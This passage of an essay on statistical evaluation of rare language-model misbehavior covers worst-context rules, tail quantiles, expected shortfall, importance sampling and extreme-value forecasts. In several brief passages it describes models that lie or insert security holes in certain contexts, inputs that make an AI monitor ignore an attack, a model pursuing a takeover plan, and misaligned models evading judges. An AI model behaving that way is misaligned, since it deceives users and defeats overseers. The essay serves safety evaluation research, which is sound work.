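Irving, Bloom and Korbak focus on a narrower class of failures than bad output in general. In their example, a model behaves well in context A but would insert a security hole into code, or lie, in a related context B. They say the model in some sense "knows" about B, meaning it would tell people about B if it were honest. The task is to find B starting from A. Anyone can confirm a proposed B by running the model on it, but finding one seems hard. They wrote in 2025 that none of the approaches they had in mind worked yet.

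Finding such contexts would have practical uses. Some developers use one AI model to monitor another, and evaluators could look for an input that makes the monitor ignore an attack. Some researchers also want to train models by having them debate each other, and evaluators could look for an argument that a model avoided and that would change who wins.

Irving, Bloom and Korbak accept that as long as attackers can get past a model's safeguards, there may always be contexts that cause bad outputs, even if the model is "not misbehaving" in some sense. They believe there is still a sensible notion of a bad context that isn't an attack, but that it is more subtle to define. The post and its comments contain several partial attempts to define it.

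#### Plausible text

A commenter suggests searching only plausible inputs, as measured, for instance, by perplexity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives each token of a text a probability of 1 in 20, its perplexity is 20. An evaluator could set a perplexity limit and exclude any context above it from S.

A limit on perplexity would exclude the meaningless strings that Bhargava and colleagues deliberately allowed, but not the prompts in the theorem, because a language model writes those and they read as ordinary text. If Soatto and colleagues are right that a user can steer a chatbot with meaningful sentences alone, the limit wouldn't rule that out either. It could also remove contexts that agents encounter every day, such as error logs, damaged files and tables of identification codes.

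*ContextBench* tests methods that edit a context to bring out a chosen behavior. It measures how strongly each method brings out the behavior and how fluent the edited text is. The best existing methods struggled to do well on both measures. Natural-looking bad contexts may be scarce, or the methods may just be poor at finding them. Some tests use models trained to misbehave under a particular condition, so the evaluator knows that a bad context exists and can check whether a method finds it.

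Another commenter would count a failure only if the scenario seems believable to the model and the model reasons about it coherently, as it would in a real case, before behaving badly. This would exclude text that merely confuses the model. However, it requires judging whether the reasoning is coherent, and a model can misbehave without writing any reasoning down.

With any of these filters, the evaluator still takes the maximum of p(c) over a set of contexts, so the rule is still a worst-context rule. The boundary of the set remains undefined, and a single context just inside it can determine whether the model passes.

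#### Small changes to a real context

The post also describes the task as making the output as harmful as possible using only small changes to a given input. S then consists of the contexts close to one that somebody has observed or has good reason to expect. The evaluator still takes a maximum, but separately for each starting context.

Searching only small changes to chosen starting contexts keeps the search close to real use, but the evaluator has to define a small change. Adding the word "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. The conditional misalignment described in the previous section can depend on a cue of only a few words. Adding that cue is a small change if the evaluator counts words, but it might be a very large one if the evaluator compares meanings. The result also applies only to the starting contexts that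 the evaluator chose.

#### Contexts that nobody designed to cause failure

The objection's best examples come from people who are trying to make a model fail, so one possible response is to exclude adversarial contexts. Whether a context is adversarial depends on its history, however, and identical texts can have different histories. A document that tells an agent to delete a folder may come from an attacker or from a careless colleague. The model receives the same tokens in both cases, so p(c) is the same.

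The evaluator's own search adds to the difficulty, because it deliberately looks for contexts that make the model fail. Excluding contexts because of who produced them would rule out everything the search finds. It is more useful to ask how plausible it is that the same context could have arisen without anyone looking for it.

A commenter on *Eliciting bad contexts* wants the model to be unlikely to enter a long stretch of bad behavior "of its own accord, under nonadversarial distributions of inputs". This standard avoids the objection that every model fails, because it allows bad contexts to exist as long as they seldom arise. But it is no longer a worst-context rule, because deciding what is "unlikely" requires weighting contexts by how often they occur. The evaluator then has to state what counts as ordinary use and measure a mean rate or a tail quantile.

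### Counting only sustained or serious misbehavior

The commenter who raised the objection also proposes a way around it. It starts by coloring every possible context red if the model does something bad there, blue if it does something good and gray if it does neither. Each token the model writes becomes part of its next context, so a long reply traces a path through these colored contexts. A single red context matters little if the path soon returns to blue or gray. A path that moves from one red region to another and stays in the red is more worrying, and an AI system carrying out a plan to take over would follow such a path.

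The evaluator can apply this by redefining p(c) as the probability of, for example, ten bad steps in a row. Suppose two models each make the first step bad with probability 0.5, so a judge who looks only at that step cannot tell them apart. In the first model, every later step is also bad with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and the chance of ten bad steps in a row is about 0.1 percent. In the second, each bad step makes the next one bad with probability 0.98, and the chance is about 42 percent.

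This is still a worst-context rule, because it changes only which behavior counts. It ignores isolated bad sentences, which are the easiest failures to provoke, and tests whether a model recovers. But the theorem still applies if its assumptions hold, because they require a bad component that stays bad. Wolf and colleagues also note that their argument holds for paragraphs instead of sentences, with different values of α and β.

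In reply to this proposal, the writer also argues that a strong attack could push a model into a long stretch of bad behavior without this counting as what the writer calls intent misalignment, roughly a failure of the model to aim at what its developers and users want. The writer agrees that such a stretch could cause a catastrophe, but does not think anyone can tell from outputs alone whether the model would have behaved that way without the attack.

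The length of misbehavior is also an imperfect sign of how serious it is. An agent can delete a database or publish private files in one step, while a model may insult a fictional character for ten paragraphs and harm nobody. Counting only consequential behavior handles both cases, but someone then has to decide how much harm is enough and whether simulated harm counts. A model that describes a dangerous action should probably not get the same result as one that performs it.

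### Limiting the search or comparing models at equal cost

Another repair is to measure how hard it is to find a bad context. A model fails if a search within a stated budget finds a context with p(c) above the threshold. Models can differ a great deal on this test, even if every model has a bad context.

The theorem supplies one simple measure of difficulty, prompt length. In the earlier example, if the bad component always misbehaves and the good one never does, five sentences of evidence raise the probability of misbehavior to only about 2 percent, while ten raise it to 99.8 percent. Wolf and colleagues therefore suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a well-aligned model. Bhargava and colleagues also use length, reporting the share of targets that no prompt of up to k tokens can reach.

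The length of a bad prompt, however, can be a poor guide to the effort needed to find it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 6 quintillion four-token prompts, so finding a bad one by trying them one after another may take enormous effort. A long prompt may be easy to find if it consists of ordinary text on an obvious subject. Evaluators can instead count model calls, computing time or hours of expert work, but these also depend on the search method and on whether the searcher can see inside the model. A better search method can therefore turn a pass into a fail even though the model hasn't changed.

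When the search has a budget, the evaluator takes the maximum over only the contexts that one search tried, so the rule is a worst-context rule in a weaker sense. A pass means that a particular search method found no failing context within a particular budget. This can still be useful if the budget is well above what a likely attacker would have.

An evaluator can also drop the pass mark and compare models using the same amount of search effort for each. The evaluator can then rank them even if every model would eventually fail, which answers the complaint that the test cannot distinguish between models. The ranking does not establish that the better model is safe enough. The search method may also suit one model better than another, in which case equal effort does not make the searches equally thorough.

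The ranking can also reverse as the budget grows. Suppose model X misbehaves with probability 0.2 in 1 of every 200 contexts, while model Y misbehaves every time in 1 of every 5,000, and neither misbehaves elsewhere. An evaluator who tries 100 random contexts has a 39 percent chance of including a bad one for X and a 2 percent chance for Y, so Y will usually look at least as good. An evaluator who tries 50,000 will almost certainly include bad contexts for both models and, with enough samples in each, will find a worst value near 0.2 for X and equal to 1 for Y. A report can show this reversal only if it gives the worst value at more than one budget.

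## Tail quantiles and tail averages

The worst-context value can depend on a context that nobody will ever send, and the worst context an evaluator finds depends on how they searched. A tail quantile avoids both problems by reporting the value of p(c) that only a fixed fraction of contexts, 1/n, exceeds. With n = 1,000, it is the 99.9th percentile. As n grows, the quantile rises until it equals the highest p(c) among contexts that have any weight.

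### Linking the fraction to use

Jones and colleagues write the fraction as 1/n because n can stand for the number of contexts the model will meet. If 1 in n contexts lies above the quantile, n independent draws will contain one such context on average. The 99th percentile is therefore a rough guide to what to expect in 100 queries, and the 99.99th percentile to what to expect in 10,000.

The quantile that 1 in n contexts exceed is a typical value for the highest p(c) in n queries. The chance that all n stay at or below it is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37 percent for large n, so the highest p(c) will exceed it about 63 percent of the time. An evaluator who wants 95 percent confidence that none of the n contexts will exceed the reported value needs to report the quantile that only about 1 in 20n contexts exceed. For a user who will create 1,000 contexts, that is 1 in 20,000.

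Here n is the number of contexts that arise independently, not the number of responses. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues treat system prompts as the contexts, assuming that developers write different ones for different applications. With 10,000 applications, n is 10,000, even if each has a million users.

Jones and colleagues also compare this approach with optimizing a prompt to cause the behavior. Optimization can find failures that are too rare to come up in practice, and it can miss failures if it searches the wrong kind of input. Sampling from the context distribution avoids such false alarms, but only if later contexts resemble the test contexts. They acknowledge that people may adapt their queries to the model.

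### Three risk measures from the quantiles

The quantiles for all values of n form a curve, from which Jones and colleagues derive three measures:

- Worst-query risk is the highest p(c) among n sampled queries. The forecast is the quantile at 1/n.
- Behavior frequency is the share of queries with p(c) above a threshold τ. To find it, they look for the n′ at which the quantile equals τ, and the share is then 1/n′.
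- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output when each of n queries gets one response, or 1 − (1 − p(c₁)) · (1 − p(c₂)) · … · (1 − p(cₙ)). They simulate it by picking a random percentile for each query and reading off the corresponding p(c).

The table shows these measures for the three imaginary models, with n = 1,000 and τ = 0.5. The aggregate risk is an average over possible draws of the 1,000 contexts.

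| | Forecast worst-query risk | Behavior frequency | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.002 | 0 | 86% |
| Model B | 0 | 1 in 2,000 | 36% |
| Model C | 0.05 | 0 | 39% |

Model A will probably misbehave at least once in 1,000 queries, even though no query has more than a 0.2 percent chance of a bad response. Behavior frequency misses this kind of risk because it counts only contexts that routinely cause the behavior. As shown earlier, the average aggregate risk depends only on the mean rate, which can be computed from the full curve of quantiles but not from a single quantile.

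Model B's forecast of 0 is unreliable because a sample of 1,000 queries has a 39 percent chance of including at least one of the model's five bad contexts. If it does, the actual worst-query risk is 0.9.

Behavior frequency also requires a choice of τ. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a similar count for fixed sets of test prompts, alongside the mean and the minimum of the per-prompt probabilities. They let the threshold vary by application.

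### Failures beyond the quantile

A quantile does not depend on how bad the contexts above it are. Model B's 99.9th percentile would still be 0 whether it misbehaved every time in its five bad contexts or only 1 percent of the time. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, make this criticism of value at risk, finance's term for a quantile of losses. Value at risk is the smallest loss in a chosen percentage of worst cases, so two portfolios can have the same value at risk and very different losses within those cases.

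A developer can improve the quantile by making a model worse. Suppose retraining changes model C so that it misbehaves every time in 10 contexts and never in the other 9,990. Its mean rate doubles from 0.0005 to 0.001, while its 99.9th percentile falls from 0.05 to 0.

A similar pattern appears in the data of Eshra and colleagues, who measured how often artificial prompts make a model write extremely long responses. Their quantiles describe response length, not p(c). For one distribution of prompts to Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, they estimated that the 99th percentile was 1,267 tokens, but that 93 percent of the responses longer than that reached at least 20,000 tokens. These estimates imply that the longest 1 percent of responses averaged at least about 18,700 tokens, or about 15 times the quantile.

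### Dependence on the context distribution

The objection that every model fails in some context is weaker against a quantile, but only because the quantile gives strange contexts little weight. Contexts in which p(c) is near 1 will not affect the 99.9th percentile, however many there are, if together they make up less than 1 in 1,000 uses. If somebody publishes a text that reliably causes misbehavior and 1 in 500 conversations comes to include it, the quantile will jump to nearly 1 without any change to the model.

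Eshra and colleagues found that changing the prompt distribution shifted their estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. When they built the prompts from Nemotron-Nano's own vocabulary instead of another model's, the share of responses reaching 20,000 tokens rose from 0.93 to 54.5 percent. The 99th percentile was therefore below 20,000 tokens with the other model's vocabulary, but with Nemotron-Nano's own, even the median was at least 20,000.

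### Averaging over the tail

The tail average reflects how bad the worst contexts are. To compute it for the worst 0.1 percent, an evaluator averages p(c) over the worst 10 of the 10,000 contexts. The result is 0.002 for model A and 0.05 for model C. For model B it is (5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0) / 10 = 0.45, so B ranks best on the quantile but worst on the tail average.

In finance, this measure is called expected shortfall or conditional value at risk. If δ is the chosen fraction and q is the tail quantile at δ, the tail average is

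T(δ) = (1/δ) · [Σ w(c) · p(c) + q · (δ − Σ w(c))]

where both sums cover the contexts with p(c) > q. The last term matters when those contexts make up less than δ. It fills the rest of the tail with contexts in which p(c) is exactly q.

Using the quantile as a cutoff can give a badly wrong tail average. Model B's quantile is 0, so averaging all contexts at or above it covers all 10,000 and gives 0.00045. Averaging only those strictly above it covers five contexts and gives 0.9. Neither is the average over the worst 10. In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche warn that averaging the losses beyond the quantile can fail when the distribution has jumps, as B's does.

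The tail average is at least the mean and at most the worst-context value. It equals the mean when δ is 1 and approaches the worst-context value as δ shrinks. A quantile can fall below the mean, as model B's does. The tail average T(δ) also cannot exceed M/δ, so if the mean rate is one in a million, the average over the worst 0.1 percent of contexts is at most one in a thousand.

### Why finance researchers preferred the tail average

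In 2001, essentially all banks and regulators used value at risk. Acerbi and Tasche argued that it did not deserve to be called a risk measure, because it broke one of four conditions that Artzner and colleagues had proposed in 1997. A measure that meets all four is called coherent. In plain words, with rough counterparts for language models, the conditions are:

- Monotonicity: a portfolio that cannot lose money has no positive risk. For models, lowering p(c) in some contexts without raising it in others must not make the result worse.
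- Subadditivity: the risk of two portfolios together is at most the sum of their separate risks. For models, the result for two kinds of misbehavior together must not exceed the sum of the separate results.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling a portfolio doubles its risk. For models, a filter that stops half of the bad responses in every context must halve the result.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed amount of cash reduces the risk by that amount. For models, raising p(c) by 0.01 in every context must raise the result by 0.01.

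Quantiles are not subadditive, meaning that the quantile of a combined loss can exceed the sum of the quantiles of its parts. Suppose a bank makes two loans of $100, each with an independent 4 percent chance of total default. The 95th percentile of the loss is $0 for each loan. But the chance that at least one defaults is 7.8 percent, so the 95th percentile for the two loans together is $100. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001) make the same point with bonds in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*. Acerbi and Tasche explain that this matters to regulators because if each branch of a bank holds enough capital for its own risk, the whole bank should have enough too, but a quantile does not guarantee this.

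When an AI developer's teams test different kinds of misbehavior separately, a tail quantile can be 0 for each kind but high for all of them together. Suppose a model deceives users with probability 0.5 in 8 of 10,000 contexts and deletes files with probability 0.5 in 8 others. The 99.9th percentile is 0 for each behavior, so both teams report a pass. But the model misbehaves with probability 0.5 in 16 contexts, so the 99.9th percentile for the two behaviors together is 0.5. The tail average, taken over the worst 10 contexts, is 0.4 for each behavior and 0.5 for both together. Adding the teams' tail averages gives 0.8, a safe upper limit on the combined tail average.

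In *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*, Tasche (2002) describes the tail average as the smallest coherent measure that is never below the quantile, among measures that depend only on the distribution of losses. The mean and the worst-context value also meet all four conditions for coherence, so coherence is not a reason to prefer the tail average to either of them.

### Bounds for language models

Several groups have used these measures to set limits on language models' output. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, considered an organization that wants a helpful chatbot and requires at least 92.5 percent of its responses to score no higher than 0.05 for toxicity. They tested 20 system prompts with Flan-T5-XXL, an early open model, on 3,500 user queries. For each one, they calculated an upper bound on the 92.5th percentile of toxicity. They rejected system prompts whose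 bound was above 0.05 and chose the most helpful of the rest.

The method guarantees that, with 95 percent probability over the choice of test queries, every accepted prompt meets the limit. On new queries, the prompt the method selected stayed below 0.05, while the prompt with the best helpfulness score exceeded 0.05. This is good evidence that a prompt chosen for its average helpfulness can exceed a limit on the tail. But the limit does not restrict the worst 7.5 percent of responses.

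The guarantee also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. In another experiment, Zollo and colleagues used ordinary queries to calculate an upper bound of 0.00078 on one prompt's median toxicity. On queries that people had written to provoke harmful answers, the median was 0.00083, slightly above the bound. They then estimated how much more common each kind of query was among these queries than among the ordinary ones and adjusted for the difference. The new bound of 0.0154 was valid but about 19 times the actual median.

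Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, limited the tail average instead, arguing that quantiles often underestimate tail risk. Their filter rejects responses above a cutoff on an automated toxicity score. They used 60 percent of 10,000 prompts to choose a cutoff that would keep the average toxicity in the worst half, quarter or tenth of cases below a target with 95 percent confidence. With Llama 2 7B, the tail averages on the remaining prompts met targets from 0.15 to 0.35. The method is meant to control human-rated toxicity, but this test used a second automated scorer in place of human raters.

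Both groups measured the toxicity of individual responses, so a bad case could come from a bad context or an unlucky sample. If a judge only labels responses good or bad, a tail average over individual responses equals M/δ, capped at 1, so it gives no information beyond the mean. A tail average becomes informative if responses have graded scores, or if the evaluator first estimates p(c) for each context.

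A later paper by the same team, *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), handles changing inputs by adjusting a control setting after observing each loss. The team proves that the tail average of the losses that occur will approach the target or fall below it, even if an adversary chooses the inputs. This removes the need to specify a context distribution, but the guarantee applies to a system with continual feedback, not the model alone.

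The guarantee takes many responses to become useful when the tail is small. After T responses, the limit on the excess over the target shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, compared with 1/T for similar methods that control the mean. On a scale from 0 to 1, the proof limits the excess to about 0.03 after a million responses if the tail is the worst tenth. For the worst 1 percent, the limit is above 2, which guarantees nothing because the excess can't be more than 1. The actual excess may be much smaller than these limits.

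It is less clear whether the tail average changes comparisons between real models. In *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026), 11 models answered 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models, two of them among the 11, scored the answers for harm. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a slightly higher mean harm score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.463 and 0.449) but a lower average over the worst 5 percent of prompts (3.499 and 3.782).

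On the prompts Abhishek and colleagues used, the mean ranks models in nearly the same order as the tail average. Only one pair of models in their table changes order, and they caution that their data cannot separate some closely ranked models. They argue that the mean hides large differences in the tail, but the highest mean is nearly 14 times the lowest, while the highest tail average is only 5 times the lowest.

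### Choosing the level

For the three imaginary models, the choice of level matters as much as the choice between the quantile and the tail average.

| Worst fraction | Quantile: A | Quantile: B | Quantile: C | Tail average: A | Tail average: B | Tail average: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.0045 | 0.005 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
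| 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

B's tail average is slightly better than C's at 1 in 100 but far worse at 1 in 1,000. The average at 1 in 100 includes 95 harmless contexts along with B's five bad ones.

An evaluator can choose the level based on the number of contexts in use, but that number depends on whose risk the evaluator wants to describe. A person who starts 1,000 conversations a year might care about the worst 1 in 1,000. A company that handles a million conversations a day would need the worst 1 in a million for one day and the worst 1 in 365 million for a year. An evaluator should state whether the level refers to a user, a customer or the whole service, and over what period.

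The choice of level is arbitrary if another level would have been just as reasonable and would have changed the verdict. Some arbitrary choices come from convention, as with the 95th percentile, and others come from the size of the test set. In a set of 901 prompts, the worst 5 percent contains about 45 prompts, but the worst 0.1 percent contains less than one. A level that suits the test set may have little to do with how many contexts the model will be used in.

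Evaluators can also adjust the limit to fit the model. To find reasonable targets for toxicity, Chen and colleagues removed the most toxic responses and calculated the tail average of the rest. In one setting, removing the worst 1 percent gave a target of 0.815, while removing the worst 20 percent gave 0.145. This is adequate for testing whether their method meets a target, but it would be circular as a safety standard because a more toxic model would get a more lenient target.

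A small change in the level can greatly change a quantile. Nemotron-Nano's quantile was 1,267 tokens at 1 in 100 prompts (the 99th percentile) but at least 20,000 at 1 in 108. Acerbi and Tasche point out that the tail average has the advantage of changing continuously with the level. An evaluator can guard against choosing a convenient level by fixing it before the test and also reporting results at several others. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, Eshra and colleagues estimated the quantile at 878 tokens for 1 in 10 prompts, 1,719 for 1 in 100 and 8,118 for 1 in 1,000.

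Developers can also leave the level adjustable, though someone still has to set it. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model the tail level as an input, and the model should respond more conservatively when the level covers a smaller fraction of the worst outcomes. The tail in this case consists of possible responses, not contexts.

When the tail level is chosen to match the scale of use, the tail is often too rare to test by random sampling. A random sample of 3,500 contexts has about a 0.35 percent chance of including one from the worst 1 in a million.

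## Estimating rare misbehavior from limited samples

A test can miss rare misbehavior in two ways. The probability of misbehavior in a given context, p(c), may be so small that thousands of responses include no bad one. Or contexts with a high p(c) may be so uncommon that the test set includes none. Evaluators can estimate a small p(c) with far fewer samples if they can draw responses from an altered copy of the model. To estimate misbehavior in contexts outside the test set, they usually have to extrapolate, which requires stronger assumptions.

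### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model gives n responses in one context and none of them is bad. If the true probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5 percent chance of it solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · log(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n clean responses, an evaluator can therefore be 95 percent confident that p(c) is at most about 3/n. The limit is 3 percent for 100 clean responses and 0.03 percent for 10,000. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes 3 million clean responses in that context.

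The same limit applies to the worst of several tested contexts if none of them shows any misbehavior. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 responses in each of 1,000 contexts and finds no misbehavior, and W is the highest p(c) among those contexts. The context with that value had only a (1 − W)^100 chance of showing no misbehavior, so W is at most about 3 percent with the same confidence. If each response instead comes from a freshly drawn context, the limit applies to the mean rate. With one response from each of 3,000 contexts and no misbehavior, the limit on the mean is 0.1 percent, but p(c) in any one of those contexts remains almost unknown.

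The limit rises if the judge misses some bad responses. If it catches 90 percent of them, the limit is about 3.3/n. If it never detects a certain kind of misbehavior, no number of responses judged clean can limit the probability of that kind.

A precise estimate of a rare misbehavior's rate requires many bad responses. Ten bad responses in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.048 to 0.18 percent. Angell and colleagues sampled more than 3 million responses from each model in their repeated-sampling test.

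### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling, the method behind the paraphrase estimates, gets more information out of each response by drawing from an altered, less safe version of the model and reweighting the results. For k responses x₁, …, x_k in context c, the estimate is

p(c) ≈ (1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · P₀(xᵢ) / P₁(xᵢ)

Here P₀(x) is the probability that the original model writes response x in this context, P₁(x) is the same probability for the altered model, and h(x) is 1 if the judge counts x as bad and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the probabilities that each model assigns to the tokens of x gives P₀(x) and P₁(x), respectively.

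The weights make the estimate correct on average. The altered model writes response x with probability P₁(x), and x contributes h(x) · P₀(x)/P₁(x) when it is written. P₁(x) cancels, so the average contribution of x is h(x) · P₀(x). Summing these over all possible responses gives p(c). This requires that the altered model can write every bad response that the original can write.

Suppose p(c) is 0.0001, and the altered model misbehaves half the time, with the same mix of bad responses as the original. Every bad response then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 250 of 500 responses will be bad, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500, which is 0.0001. If the evaluator sampled 500 responses from the original model instead, there would be a 95 percent chance of seeing no bad responses.

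The estimate is much less reliable if the two models misbehave in different ways. Suppose 90 percent of the original model's bad responses are of a kind that the altered model writes only once in 10,000 tries, while the altered model writes the other kind half the time. A test with 500 responses will then miss the main kind 95 percent of the time and produce an estimate of 0.00001, which is ten times too low. In the other 5 percent of tests, one response with a very large weight will raise the estimate to about 0.0018, which is 18 times too high. The estimate is still correct on average over many tests, but an evaluator usually runs only one.

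Altering the model more strongly makes bad responses more common but can also make them less like the original's. Angell and colleagues therefore tested several altered versions of each model on 10 percent of the requests and kept the one that should give the steadiest estimates. With 1,000 responses per request, its estimates generally matched those from 10,000 responses by the unaltered model. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

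They also tested two kinds of misbehavior that can occur when users ask for nothing harmful: flattering agreement with the user and made-up facts. On 20 leading questions for each, importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. It helped more with flattery, the rarer of the two.

The comparison on harmful requests leaves out any request that produced no harmful response in 10,000 ordinary samples. It is therefore good evidence for probabilities down to roughly 1 in 10,000, but it cannot confirm the much smaller values the method also produces.

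#### Where the method does not reach

Angell and colleagues suggest that later work might not need a model's weights, and could use more limited access, such as to the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens.

The judge's mistakes cause more error here than in ordinary sampling. In the example above, the altered model gives harmless responses half the time and the original gives them nearly always, so a harmless response has an average weight of about 2. Wrongly flagging one of them adds about 2/500, or 0.004, to an estimate that should be 0.0001. Angell and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could misbehave in ways the judge doesn't detect.

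The tests covered only single replies from models that do not write out their reasoning first. For a longer conversation, the evaluator would need to simulate the user and multiply the weights from every turn. The product of many weights can vary enormously, so long agent tasks may need far more samples than single replies.

#### Following promising partial responses

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) present a related method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that samples only from the original model. It periodically checks partly written responses and allocates more samples to those that seem likely to end in misbehavior, while tracking how much probability each one represents. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on safety tasks. However, the method uses the model's internal activity to choose which partial responses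 to prioritize, so it also requires access to the model's internals.

The ideal guide would be the exact probability that a partial response will end in misbehavior. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that evaluators can't simply compute this probability, because before the first token it is p(c) itself, the number they want to estimate. Training a separate predictor is also difficult, because an event with probability p produces, on average, only one positive example per 1/p ordinary responses. Evaluators therefore have to use an approximate guide.

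In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapt methods from statistical physics to estimate how likely rare responses are and to study what those responses have in common. They tested readability in a model trained on simple children's stories, so their results are not direct evidence about safety failures.

### Extending the tail beyond the test set

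Even if we knew p(c) exactly for 1,000 test contexts, we wouldn't know the highest p(c) among 100,000. Jones and colleagues forecast that maximum from the pattern among the highest values in the test set.

They first convert each p(c) into a score:

score = −log(−log p(c))

The score rises with p(c). It is −2.63 for a probability of one in a million, −1.53 for 1 percent and 0.37 for 50 percent. Let S be the share of contexts that score above a given level. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of S follows a straight line:

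log S = a · score + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer contexts reach higher scores. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set, which for 1,000 contexts means the top 1 percent. To find the score that only 1 in n contexts exceeds, set S to 1/n. Then −log n = a · score + b, so

score = −(log n + b) / a

The formula in the paper has log n − b where this one has log n + b. The minus sign seems to be a misprint, because it does not follow from the straight line and the derivation in the paper's appendix agrees with the plus sign.

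Converting the score back gives p(c) = exp(−exp(−score)), which always lies between 0 and 1. When the scores fall on a straight line, −log p(c) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In the table's example, 1 percent of test contexts have a p(c) above one in a million, and 0.1 percent have a p(c) above 1 in 10,000.

| Share of contexts above this level | p(c) | −log p(c) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
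| 1 in 100, measured | 0.000001 | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| 1 in 1,000, measured | 0.0001 | 9.2 | −2.22 |
| 1 in 10,000, forecast | 0.0022 | 6.1 | −1.81 |
| 1 in 100,000, forecast | 0.017 | 4.1 | −1.41 |
| 1 in 1 million, forecast | 0.065 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

−log p(c) falls by a third from the first row to the second, and the forecast assumes it keeps falling by a third with each later row. No context in the test had a p(c) much above 1 in 10,000, yet the forecast for the worst of about 100,000 contexts is 1.7 percent. Here a is about −5.7 and b is about −19.5. With the misprinted sign, the forecast would be 99.6 percent.

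#### Why the tail might be straight

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three standard shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of S is nearly a straight line far out in the tail.

The theory does not establish that language models' scores belong to the Gumbel type, but Jones and colleagues give an informal reason to expect it. Taking the highest p(c) among more and more queries resembles optimizing for the behavior, and language models' error falls in a similarly regular way when they are trained with more computation. The researchers treat the line mainly as an assumption to test against data, and suggest that later work check how well each of the three shapes fits.

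If the line continued indefinitely, p(c) would approach 1 in rare enough contexts. In the example, about 1 in 2.4 billion contexts would have a p(c) above 0.5. The line can't continue indefinitely for every model. If a model recovers from bad text so reliably that p(c) never exceeds 0.1, its tail must bend away from the line at some point.

The line can also miss a separate group of bad contexts, such as prompts that contain a rare cue. If the test set includes no such prompts, the ten highest scores will come from contexts unrelated to the cue. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

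The forecast is also sensitive to the highest measured values. If the 1 in 1,000 level in the example were 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would drop from 1.7 to 0.3 percent. If that level were 3 in 10,000, the forecast would rise to 6 percent. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

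Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries about each, then used 100, 500 or 1,000 of them to forecast the highest p(c) among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, which had not had safety training.

A log-normal baseline, used for comparison, fits a bell curve to all the scores and calculates from it the highest value to expect. The forecasts from the ten highest scores were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can make a developer think a model is safer than it is. The baseline probably does worse because it relies on the many ordinary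 contexts, which contain little information about the tail.

The remaining errors could be very large. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Much of this error may be harmless, since some of the true values were far too small to matter and the average absolute error was below 0.02. In a public summary of the work, Jones and colleagues cite a higher figure, 86 percent within a factor of ten, but it covers only forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

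Even a forecast that is accurate to within a factor of ten may not be enough to tell whether a model meets a threshold. If the forecast is 1.7 percent, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.17 to 17 percent, so it could be above or below a threshold of 1 percent.

#### A stand-in for p(c)

In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues did not measure p(c) directly but chose one harmful sentence for each substance and computed the probability that the model would write exactly that sentence. The calculation takes a single pass through the model and always gives a value above zero. But a model can convey the same information in many other ways, so the probability of one sentence may be far below the probability of a harmful response.

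A smaller test sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly, using 10,000 queries per substance and 100 to 500 responses per query. A response counted as harmful if it contained a certain keyword. The forecasts of the highest p(c) had an average absolute error of 0.17, and in 75 percent of cases they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 0.5. This test comes closer to measuring what an evaluator wants to know, though a keyword can appear in a harmless response.

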